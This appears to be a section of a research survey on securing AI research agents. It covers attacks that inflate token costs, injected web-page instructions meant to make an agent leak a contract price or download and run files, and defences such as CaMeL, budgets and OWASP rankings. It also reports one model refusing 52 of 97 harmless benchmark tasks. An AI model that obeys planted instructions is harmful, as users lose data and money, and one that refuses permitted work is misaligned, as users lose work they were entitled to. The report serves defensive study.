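*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focused on inflating the model's output. A malicious tool withheld its answer until the agent had called it several times, and each call required the model to write a long sequence. The tool then returned the correct answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. On one set of tasks, the attack raised Mistral Large's output from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, or 658 times as many.

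Here too, a high ratio does not mean a high bill. Mistral Large had the highest ratio in the experiment but wrote the fewest tokens under attack. ByteDance's Seed model had the lowest ratio, 66, but wrote 85,037 tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, Mistral Large's output would cost $0.86 and Seed's would cost $1.28.

The attack also cut the speed of other users' harmless tasks on the same hardware by about half, which would matter to a company that hosts its own model. Safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because they look for harmful content and these exchanges contained none.

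Zhou and colleagues used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack on a working installation of OpenClaw with three commercial models. Dong and Lu hid the attack in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that users install to teach the agent a new task.

The attack increased total input to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of an ordinary request. An earlier version of the paper reported 6 to 7 times, the figure that Zhang and colleagues cite. The highest ratio was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the cost of a request rose from 1.9 to 28.6 cents. The ratio was lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the cost was higher, rising from 19 cents to $1.01, and the attack also prevented Claude from completing the task. These costs are upper limits because Dong and Lu ignored caching discounts, and more than 90% of the input in the strongest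 attacks came from the cache.

The agents in this test could run code, and some wrote short scripts to produce the long sequences instead of generating them token by token. Output never exceeded 5,333 tokens, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in the simulator. The agents still had to resend the growing history with each call, so a capable agent avoided much of the output cost but not the input cost.

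The table shows how the three measures differ.

| Test | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio | Corresponding amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All input in a session with the input of its first call | 14,293 | At most $3.40 in any priced session |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output per query with and without the attack | 658 | 57,255 output tokens |
| Dong and Lu | Input under attack with input for an ordinary request | 16.4 | 218,697 input tokens, or up to $0.29 including output |

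### What an attacker can do with only a web page

To use any of these attacks, the attacker has to get a tool or skill installed, or break into one the victim already uses. Publishing a web page is much easier. A page that the agent fetches also enters the conversation as a tool result, so the attacker can try the same three ways of raising the bill.

How much a large page adds to the input depends on the tool that fetches it. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) examined a production search system that selects passages before passing them to the model. The system processed a median of 761 KB of web code per test query but gave the model only 7.1 KB of text. Padding a page would add little to the bill in such a system. The risk is greater when a tool passes on whole pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) notes that token costs are highest for pages above 128 kB, and that real pages often exceed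 this size. Limiting the length of fetched text would prevent one page from filling the context window.

An attacker can increase a model's output by putting a difficult problem on a page the model reads. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning models, using a page that contained both a decoy problem and the information the user needed. The models worked on the decoy in their hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question correctly. They used 13 times as many reasoning tokens as normal on a set of questions about current facts, and 46 times as many on questions about short passages of text.

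Decoys that are easier for people sometimes made models use more tokens than harder ones did. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. At $270 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, 21,080 tokens would cost $5.69. If the user has a free account or a flat subscription, the company that runs the application pays.

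The maximum output of a single call limits what one decoy can cost. When Zhou and colleagues adapted the attack to their own tasks, it produced at most about 13,000 tokens per query, far fewer than their malicious tool did. They put the decoy in the user's query because their tasks involved no web pages, so the test doesn't show how well a decoy would work on a page. The decoy had little effect on Llama 3.3, which wrote 389 tokens instead of 260.

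A page can affect an agent for longer if the agent keeps the page in its history. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combined a difficult problem with instructions that influenced how the agent reasoned in later steps. The agent used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens as normal, but completed its tasks about as accurately as before. The attack first had to get the agent to open the attacker's page. That step might be unnecessary against a research agent, which opens unfamiliar pages as part of its job.

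An attacker can also try to prolong the session with a website that always has another page to read. Ayush Paul's coffee shop site similarly got Claude to follow about 30 links, although it did so to steal data. If such a site returned 4,000 tokens per page for 30 calls, the formula gives 1.89 million tokens, or $7.56 at the prices in the earlier example. Anthropic's later ban on following links from fetched pages would prevent this, so a rule against data leaks can also limit costs.

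*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) claims that attackers have already made OpenClaw request large web pages repeatedly to use up other people's quotas. The available measurements, however, come from researchers' own systems. These measurements suggest that a web page can raise costs considerably, but that an attacker who controls a tool has more influence over how long the agent keeps running.

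Dividing the work between agents partly limits the cost. If the furniture maker's research agent reads a bloated page and passes on half a page of findings, the firm does not pay for the orchestrator and the operator agent to read the original. The firm still pays for the page on each of the research agent's later calls.

### Shortening the history

Much of the cost comes from resending old tool results, so an obvious defence is to remove them. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping the results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short lists of facts. They tested each method with models from two providers. Ordinary software compiled the lists, so this required no extra model calls.

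In tasks where the tool kept repeating the relevant facts and adding useless text, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deletion or compression, after caching discounts. In tasks that required information from earlier results, the agent completed only 2 of 12 with each provider when it used deletion. With compression, it completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other.

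Compression is therefore the better choice when the software can identify which facts matter. Doing so was relatively easy in this experiment because each step supplied a distinct record that the task required. It would be harder with a forum thread about wood glue, where a passing remark might matter later. The furniture maker could have a model write the summaries, but that would cost more, and text on the page could influence the summary.

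### Four limits on a session

Compression does not stop an attacker from keeping the agent busy. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits, which the software running the agent checks before each new call to the provider. The table shows the middle of the three settings they tested.

| What the software limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 20,000 per call and 50,000 per session |
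| Growth in input between calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the size of the first call |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Cost so far | $0.10 per session |

The growth limit catches a sudden flood of text, and the others catch attacks that build up slowly. The rule based on the size of the first call applies only when the input grows by more than 2,000 tokens, which prevents false alarms in very short conversations.

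The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under all three settings, and the limits stopped every one. A recording cannot adapt to a defence, so they also constructed seven sequences to test individual limits, most of which were designed to stay below the growth limit. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105 under the middle setting. This slightly exceeded the cost limit because the software only stops the call after the one that crosses the limit.

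The growth limit caused false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 harmless test sessions, but the limit on consecutive tool-use turns interrupted all 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Applying the turn limit only when the input was also growing suspiciously solved this problem, though the cost limit still stopped seven of the tasks.

The middle settings would be far too strict for most web research. In the example with 4,000-token results, the first three calls cost 10.8 cents, so the software would stop the agent before the fourth. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to choose limits that suit their tasks. Higher limits still cap the loss, but they let an attacker spend more.

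The researchers also scanned 3,830 public code repositories for tool servers and the software that connects them to agents. Only 71 contained any visible version of these limits, and none contained all four. The scan does not measure how many agents lack protection, because the limits belong mainly in the software that runs the agent, which the scan did not cover.

### Releasing money as the task progresses

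A fixed budget can stop legitimate work as well as an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested an alternative in which the agent's spending limit starts at $0.10, then rises to $0.13 after it completes seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after it completes all ten. The software checks the milestones itself and ignores any progress reported by the model or the tool.

With this policy, the agent completed 22 of 24 harmless tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The fixed limit interrupted nine tasks, and the progress-based limit interrupted none. The average cost was 11.3 cents per task instead of 9.9 cents.

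The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from checking progress, because the more successful policy also let the agent spend more. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have done just as well on harmless tasks, but it would have let an attacker use up the extra six cents even when the agent was making no progress.

The order of the tests also affected the results under the fixed limit. The agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that policy ran first, but 9 of 12 when it ran second. The provider may have cached some of the text by then, which would have made the second run cheaper. Under the progress-based policy, the agent completed 11 of 12 tasks whether that policy ran first or second.

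### Budgets for each part of a task

An attacker who cannot push an agent over its budget can still use up the budget before the agent finishes, so the company loses the result rather than extra money. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a defence that tries to prevent both losses.

Their software divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask receives one token budget based on normal runs, and the agent cannot get another by retrying or changing its plan. Every call passes through a gateway that reserves the call's maximum cost in advance, as the budget counters that prevent accidental overruns do. When the software interrupts a subtask, it can remove the suspicious text and let the agent try again using a small shared reserve that cannot be refilled during the task.

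The researchers tested the system on simulated customer service tasks for airlines, shops, banks and telephone companies. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets or gateway. The table shows token use and success rates for the strongest version of each attack on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Reduction with it | Success without | Success with |
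|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | not stated | 3 points lower |
| Useless text in up to four results | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

Without an attack, the unprotected agent used 179,400 tokens per task. The false errors raised this by about a fifth, so the defence had little waste to remove. The defence was most useful against the large result, which made the unprotected agent use about five times as many tokens as normal.

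Across all attack strengths, the shared reserve raised task success rates from 21–31% to 55–64%. Without an attack, the defence barely changed the overall success rate or token use of the Qwen model. Chen and colleagues measured only tokens, so their percentages do not translate directly into savings on a bill with different prices for input, output and cached text.

Both the progress-based budget and this system depend on software that can check whether the agent has achieved something. For a customer service task, the software can look in the company's records to see whether the agent has changed a booking or issued a refund. The furniture maker has no such records to check when an agent searches for cheaper glue. Its software could check that each supplier in the findings has a price and a link, but a malicious page can easily provide both.

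## Designs that separate web reading from private data and powerful tools

Many of the defences described so far try to recognise a hostile page, message or request, but attackers who know how such a filter works have repeatedly found text that gets past it. Three proposals from 2025 instead assume that a model will sometimes obey a hostile page, and limit what the system can do afterwards.

### Meta's Rule of Two

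Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of the three. It lists three properties that an agent can have:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve the agent's actions. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but is broader, because C includes actions such as deleting a file.

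One of Meta's examples is a web research assistant with properties A and C. It uses a browser without the user's logins, and its designers limit the private data it receives beyond the first prompt. Because that limit doesn't cover the first prompt, the assistant would still receive the furniture maker's brief, which contained the €4.10 contract price.

A designer can also follow the rule for each agent separately and still build an unsafe system. The furniture maker's research agent has A and C, and its operator agent appears to have only B and C. But the operator agent receives findings from the web, so it also has A unless something removes hostile text from them first.

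If developers follow the rule, an injection in an untrusted page cannot reach private data and send it out without a check. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false information in the agent's answer, and that it fails if users approve actions without looking. Meta also mentions user friction and lost functions as drawbacks but does not measure them.

Human approval may be a weak safeguard in practice. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes a study in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a programming agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the study to promote its automatic screening, which it says would have blocked 89% of these actions.

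OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, instead restricts property C by limiting the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injections can still affect the accuracy of an answer. According to Willison, the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, so OpenAI regards it as suited to people at elevated risk.

### Six design patterns

Meta's rule covers which combinations to avoid, but not how to pass information between the parts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

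| Pattern | Rule | What hostile content can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model's choices, because it reads no outside content |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what a planned call contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Falsify the value for its own document |
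| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data |

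The last pattern mainly protects against hostile text in the user's own message, for example text copied from a website.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten hypothetical products and describe the drawbacks qualitatively. For instance, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. They doubt that an agent for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees with today's models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns.

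### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working version of the fifth pattern. It also fixes a weakness in the fourth, the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. With the dual LLM pattern, hostile text in the notes cannot add a step, but it can replace Bob's address with an attacker's.

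Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system prevents this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the notes.
2. The program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the address in the notes.
3. The software running the program records that the address came from the notes.
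4. Before the program sends the email, the software checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user.

The first step fixes the possible sequences of actions, and the policies control where data may go. Neither depends on a model recognising an attack. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may tire of approving requests. Willison shares this concern, though he calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees.

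### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

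The policies seem to cause much of this drop in completed tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on the 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with policies and 13 to 17 without them. The paper's own system completed only 8 to 10 with policies, so the problem is not specific to CaMeL. In normal use, people could approve some of the blocked steps, which would allow more tasks to be completed but give people more requests to read.

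But switching the policies off is risky. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, presumably because the attacks changed data rather than the sequence of steps. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

All three papers propose competing designs, and their adaptations of CaMeL may understate its performance. Even so, all three report that CaMeL gives strong protection and that its policies block many legitimate tasks.

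### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can still fail when every agent in it uses CaMeL. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, one of which contains an instruction to email them to an outsider.

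The database agent and the orchestrator treat the records as data, so neither changes its program. But the orchestrator includes the summary in a written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats this request as coming from its user, and its privileged model writes a program that also emails the records to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If an agent that reads untrusted data has a subordinate, some user request will lead it to include the data in its instructions to that subordinate. If the agent has only a superior, the superior can receive the data and include it in its own next instruction. The proof does not show that ordinary tasks often fail this way.

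The multi-CaMeL design splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read. The other contains data from tools, which that model can refer to by name but cannot see. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers tested this by splitting AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. They used no policies, so the zero applies to attacks that add steps but is little evidence about false data.

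On a second benchmark with 112 tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The fixed programs alone caused these losses, so adding policies would probably increase them.

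The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of the output format to every tool. Web pages have no common format, so a research system has to create one.

### The glue system, rebuilt

The furniture maker can combine these ideas. Its manager still wants the system to find cheaper suppliers, compare them with the current contract and email the finance director, but the system now divides the work differently.

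| Part | What its model can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The manager's request | Write the program |
| Query writer | A public description of the product and the completed forms | Send search queries and choose pages |
| Readers, one for each page | One web page | Fill in a form |
| Operator | The approved program and the form's field names | Prepare the savings calculation and an email template |

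The form has fields for the price per kilo, the currency, the minimum order, the date and whether the supplier delivers to the firm's country. Each field accepts only a number, a date or an item from a short list. Ordinary software fetches the pages, checks the forms and discards everything else. The supplier's name has to be free text, so the software stores it under a label such as "supplier 3". No model sees the name again, and the software inserts it into the finished email.

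The program runs in a fixed order. The query writer and the readers first collect offers. The software then ends all web access, opens the contract, calculates the savings and fills in the email template. This follows the one-way switch in Meta's rule, under which an agent can browse first but loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The final email is an exception to that cutoff, but it can go only to the finance director. The manager approves the program once, before the search begins.

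The readers process most of the text, and their task is simple. Willison notes that CaMeL's quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than its planner, and the same would apply to the readers.

Suppose a supplier's page contains an instruction for AI agents to add the buyer's current price to a web address and open it. The reader may try to follow it, but it doesn't have the price and cannot open an address. If it copied the instruction into the form, the software would reject it. Even if the form failed to block the instruction, the query writer couldn't leak the price, because the manager's brief no longer contains it. The software opens the contract only after web requests are no longer possible.

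The search company still learns that somebody is looking for glue. If the email linked only to suppliers that beat €4.10, and the director's mail program loaded previews, each of those suppliers could also infer that its price was lower than the current one. Showing the addresses as plain text prevents these automatic requests, but a supplier could still make the same inference if the director visited its site.

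The attacker in the earlier example began the hijack by claiming, in a false error message, that the price list would open only if someone downloaded and ran it. Here the reader has no field for error messages, so it reports the price as missing. If the attacker put the command in the field for the supplier's name, the operator's model would never receive it. The program has no step for downloading files, and the shell that calculates the savings has no network connection.

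However, the finance director would see that name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model can still write text that misleads the people who receive it. The software should therefore limit the name's length and flag anything that does not look like a company name.

### Research that has to change its plan

The main objection to all these designs, raised by Luo and colleagues, is that a plan fixed in advance cannot protect the direction of research. Because of this limit, the rebuilt system fixes only some decisions in advance. Its planner can decide who receives the email, which private files the system opens, which details it compares and when web access ends, and it can set a spending limit. It cannot predict which suppliers the search will find, which follow-up queries will help or when the search will have found enough.

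The query writer can make those decisions during the search. If the forms give it too little information, the designer can let it read whole pages, since it holds no private data and can only search. A hostile page could then make it search for an invented quality measure or waste its budget, but could not gain access to the contract.

Some discoveries do not fit the form. A trade magazine might report that a cheap glue covers only half as much wood per kilo. The planner would then need a new field for coverage and a different calculation. One option is to show the proposed field to the manager and start again with a new program if the manager approves. This lets the system use real discoveries, but an attacker could propose the "Seasonal Creep Index" in the same way, and the manager might accept it.

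The software could also call the planner again after every step, but this can use far more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports the token overhead for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It was 1.88 times with planning at the start, and 29.6 times in a different design that called the planner again at every step with the full history.

A plan can also be too flexible to protect anything. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a user told an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any of them. The program was fixed before the agent read the file, but an attacker could still use it to do almost anything the agent could. Whoever approves the furniture maker's program should therefore check what its branches allow.

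### False facts in valid fields

The form checks the type of value a reader enters, not whether it is true. A price of €2.90 is a valid number even if the supplier has no glue to sell. Three digits carry about 10 bits of information, which is too little for an instruction but enough for a false price. The program would then calculate the savings correctly but send the director a misleading comparison.

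CaMeL has the same limit. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had let a document direct a payment. The CaMeL paper regards this case as outside its scope because following the document was part of the task. In the other, a travel task, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark counted this as an attack. Since several independent systems fail on the same cases, *The LLMbda Calculus* suggests that tracking data flow cannot solve them.

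The form reduces what an attacker can falsify. An invented quality measure cannot enter the final ranking because the form has no field for it. Each reader sees only one page, so hostile text there cannot affect how the system reads a competitor's page. The software can also reject prices from outside the supplier's own domain, although this excludes price lists published by distributors.

These restrictions also exclude useful evidence. For example, the form has no field for a forum thread about glue that fails in winter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for a system that summarises product reviews by sorting them into fixed categories. A malicious review can still praise its product in every category, and the user has to choose the categories and may miss one that matters.

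If the operator could place orders as well as send comparisons, the firm would need a binding quote before acting on a price. A second website would be weaker confirmation because the attacker could own it too.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore hostile instructions, and the best results have improved quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It includes results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures:

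| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The system card also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic chose which results to publish, including those for its competitors, so independent tests would be more convincing.

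The type of agent can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. Attacks therefore probably fail every time in some scenarios and eventually succeed in others if repeated enough.

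Training is easier to adopt than a new design because it leaves the agent free to plan as it reads, but it can still make the agent less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test. The model completed 69% of the tasks in runs without CaMeL, so some of the refusals must have come from runs with it.

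A model that resists hidden instructions also works well with a separated design. In the rebuilt system, a more resistant model is less likely to falsify a form when it reads a hidden instruction, and the separation keeps the contract out of reach if the model does obey. Neither helps when a supplier publishes a false price.

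## How the three threats are ranked in design

The furniture maker can't build every safeguard at once. Keeping the contract file away from anything that reads the web requires redesigning the whole system, while a spending limit may take an afternoon. Published rankings of the threats could help the firm decide where to start, but they put different threats first because they measure different things.

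### What a ranking weighs

The usual starting point is the expected loss:

expected loss = expected number of events × average damage per event

The damage also depends on whether anyone can undo it and how soon somebody notices. The remedy's drawbacks, including any useful tasks it blocks, affect the order of work too. The table applies these five factors to the glue example.

| | Leaked contract price | Sabotaged comparison | Runaway loop |
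|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Depends on the model and the pages it reads | Depends on whether planted pages reach the agent | Fairly high, even without an attacker |
| Damage | A supplier negotiates knowing the current price | The firm buys the wrong glue | The bill |
| Can it be undone? | No, but the price becomes outdated | Yes, until somebody acts on it | The money is gone, but the task can restart |
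| When does someone notice? | Possibly never | When somebody checks, or when the glue fails | When the bill arrives, at the latest |
| Remedy | Keep the price out of the brief | Get a binding quote before ordering | Set a spending limit |

Early detection helps most with loops. A loop that costs $20 an hour will have cost $80 after four hours and $5,000 after 250 hours, or just over ten days. Detection helps less with leaks because the first successful request does most of the damage. The firm can still prevent further leaks and change a stolen password, but it cannot take back a price that a competitor has seen.

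### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models.

Practitioners voted on the order, as in earlier years, but this time OWASP also compared their votes with recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project, told ReversingLabs that OWASP had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

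Five entries bear directly on the three threats:

- Prompt injection is first.
- Sensitive information disclosure is second.
- Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third.
- Unbounded consumption, which includes runaway bills, rose from tenth to sixth.
- Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count could also be low because injections do little damage. Some cases may also be recorded under another category, because an injection that steals data is also a disclosure.

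A weighted average of the two rankings would have produced a different list. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its average would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on disclosure. If both ranked disclosure second, its average would be 2, which would put it above prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined the results another way or used its judgment to keep prompt injection first.

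Misinformation had the largest gap between the two rankings. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. The entry covers any false output that influences a decision or an agent's action, including errors that nobody planted. The gap suggests that practitioners may underestimate the kind of harm a false glue comparison can do.

OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers systems that act through tools. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ranks agent goal hijack first, followed by the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. It ranks insecure communication between agents seventh and cascading failures eighth.

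Leaks and costs have no entries of their own on this list. Its example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant send out private data. The list classifies that leak by its cause, whereas the LLM list has separate entries for the cause and the result. A company that compares the two lists without noticing this difference might conclude that leaks matter less once a model can act.

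### Break rates in Agent-Fence

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) ranked attacks by how often they succeed. It tested eight agent designs based on systems such as AutoGPT, CrewAI and LangGraph. All eight used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences between them would come from the design.

The tasks were 91 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one source. Each agent had to plan its research, identify sources, answer with citations and respond to follow-up questions. The researchers introduced 14 kinds of attack gradually over the conversation. They counted a security break if the log showed, for example, that the agent had exceeded its tool budget, obeyed somebody without authority or adopted a goal from hostile text. They counted a wrong answer only if the log linked it to the attack.

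Denial of wallet had the highest average break rate, at 62%. Authorization confusion, in which an agent mistakes whose authority it is acting on, had a rate of 54%. Poisoned search material caused breaks in 47% of runs, and manipulating the agent's plan caused them in 44%. Direct and indirect prompt injection were both below 20%.

These rates do not show that denial of wallet does the most damage. Every run included an attack, so the rates do not measure how often attackers try. The researchers did not measure financial losses, and a run that went only slightly over budget could count as a break. None of the 14 attacks was specifically the theft of private data, so the study provides no basis for ranking leaks against the other two threats.

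The paper also contradicts itself. It gives the break rate for denial of wallet as 62% in one place and 58% in another, and both are too high to match its table of results for each design. The table marks a design as exposed to an attack if the attack succeeds in at least 30% of runs under standard settings. Only three of the eight designs are marked as exposed to denial of wallet. Even if the attack succeeded in every run against those three and in just under 30% of runs against the other five, the average would be about 56%. Only one design is marked as exposed to authorization confusion, so the average for that attack could not exceed 39%. All eight are marked as exposed to direct prompt injection, which is impossible with an average below 20%. The paper's ranking of the attacks is therefore unreliable.

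Puppala and colleagues also loosened restrictions in the agents' settings one at a time, such as the number of retries or the range of tools. The break rate for denial of wallet rose from 58% to 81%, and the rate for abuse of code execution rose from 22% to 49%. The success rates of attacks through poisoned search material and manipulated plans rose by less than ten percentage points. They conclude that some risks are "knob-fixable", meaning that a developer can reduce them by changing a setting, while others require a different design. In a separate test, turning off retries reduced exposure to denial of wallet, though they don't report by how much.

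The table shows where each threat appears in the three rankings.

| Ranking | Leaks | Hijacking and sabotage | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | 2nd | 1st, 3rd and 7th | 6th | Votes and recorded incidents |
| OWASP, agentic applications | No separate entry | 1st and 2nd, among others | No separate entry | Expert judgment and example incidents |
| Puppala and colleagues | Not tested separately | 2nd, 3rd and 4th | 1st | Share of attacked runs with a security break |

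### What a severity score captures

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10, to decide which software flaws to fix first. Its base score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and what privileges or user actions it requires. It also reflects the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

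Version 4.0 rates these losses separately for the system with the flaw and for other systems the attack can reach. This suits multi-agent systems, because a page that hijacks the furniture maker's orchestrator may cause the most serious damage at the operator agent, and the score can include that damage.

The score does not account for how often an attack will happen. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The security company Rapid7 (2023) explains that the base score covers only severity, and that organisations using the software must add information about current threats and their own circumstances. Version 4.0 also has an optional rating for recovery, but Rapid7 describes it as covering whether a system can resume service after an attack. An attacker would still have the stolen contract even if the system recovered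 automatically within seconds.

The base score captures financial costs poorly, because a research agent in a loop may remain available while its bill grows. An attack that only runs up a bill, without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, has a base score of zero. The score describes attacks, so it doesn't cover a loop that starts without an attacker.

CVSS also scores one flaw at a time, whereas an agent can cause harm through several steps that look safe individually. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, the security engineer Elad Meged describes programming agents that process requests from strangers. In his example, the software approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default, and the two decisions together leak a secret. A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI connected with his research received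 the maximum score of 10. CVSS could rate its severity once somebody had found it, but a designer who scored each step separately beforehand might have found nothing to fix.

OWASP is developing an extension for agents called AIVSS. An assessor rates ten characteristics of the system, such as its independence, tools, memory and contact with other agents, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings add up to F, and the score before any reduction for safeguards is:

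AIVSS = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T

T depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and is normally 0.97. In one example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but F is 6.5, so the calculation adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the score to 7.1. In another example, a hostile message makes other agents fail, and the score rises from 7.1 to 9.4.

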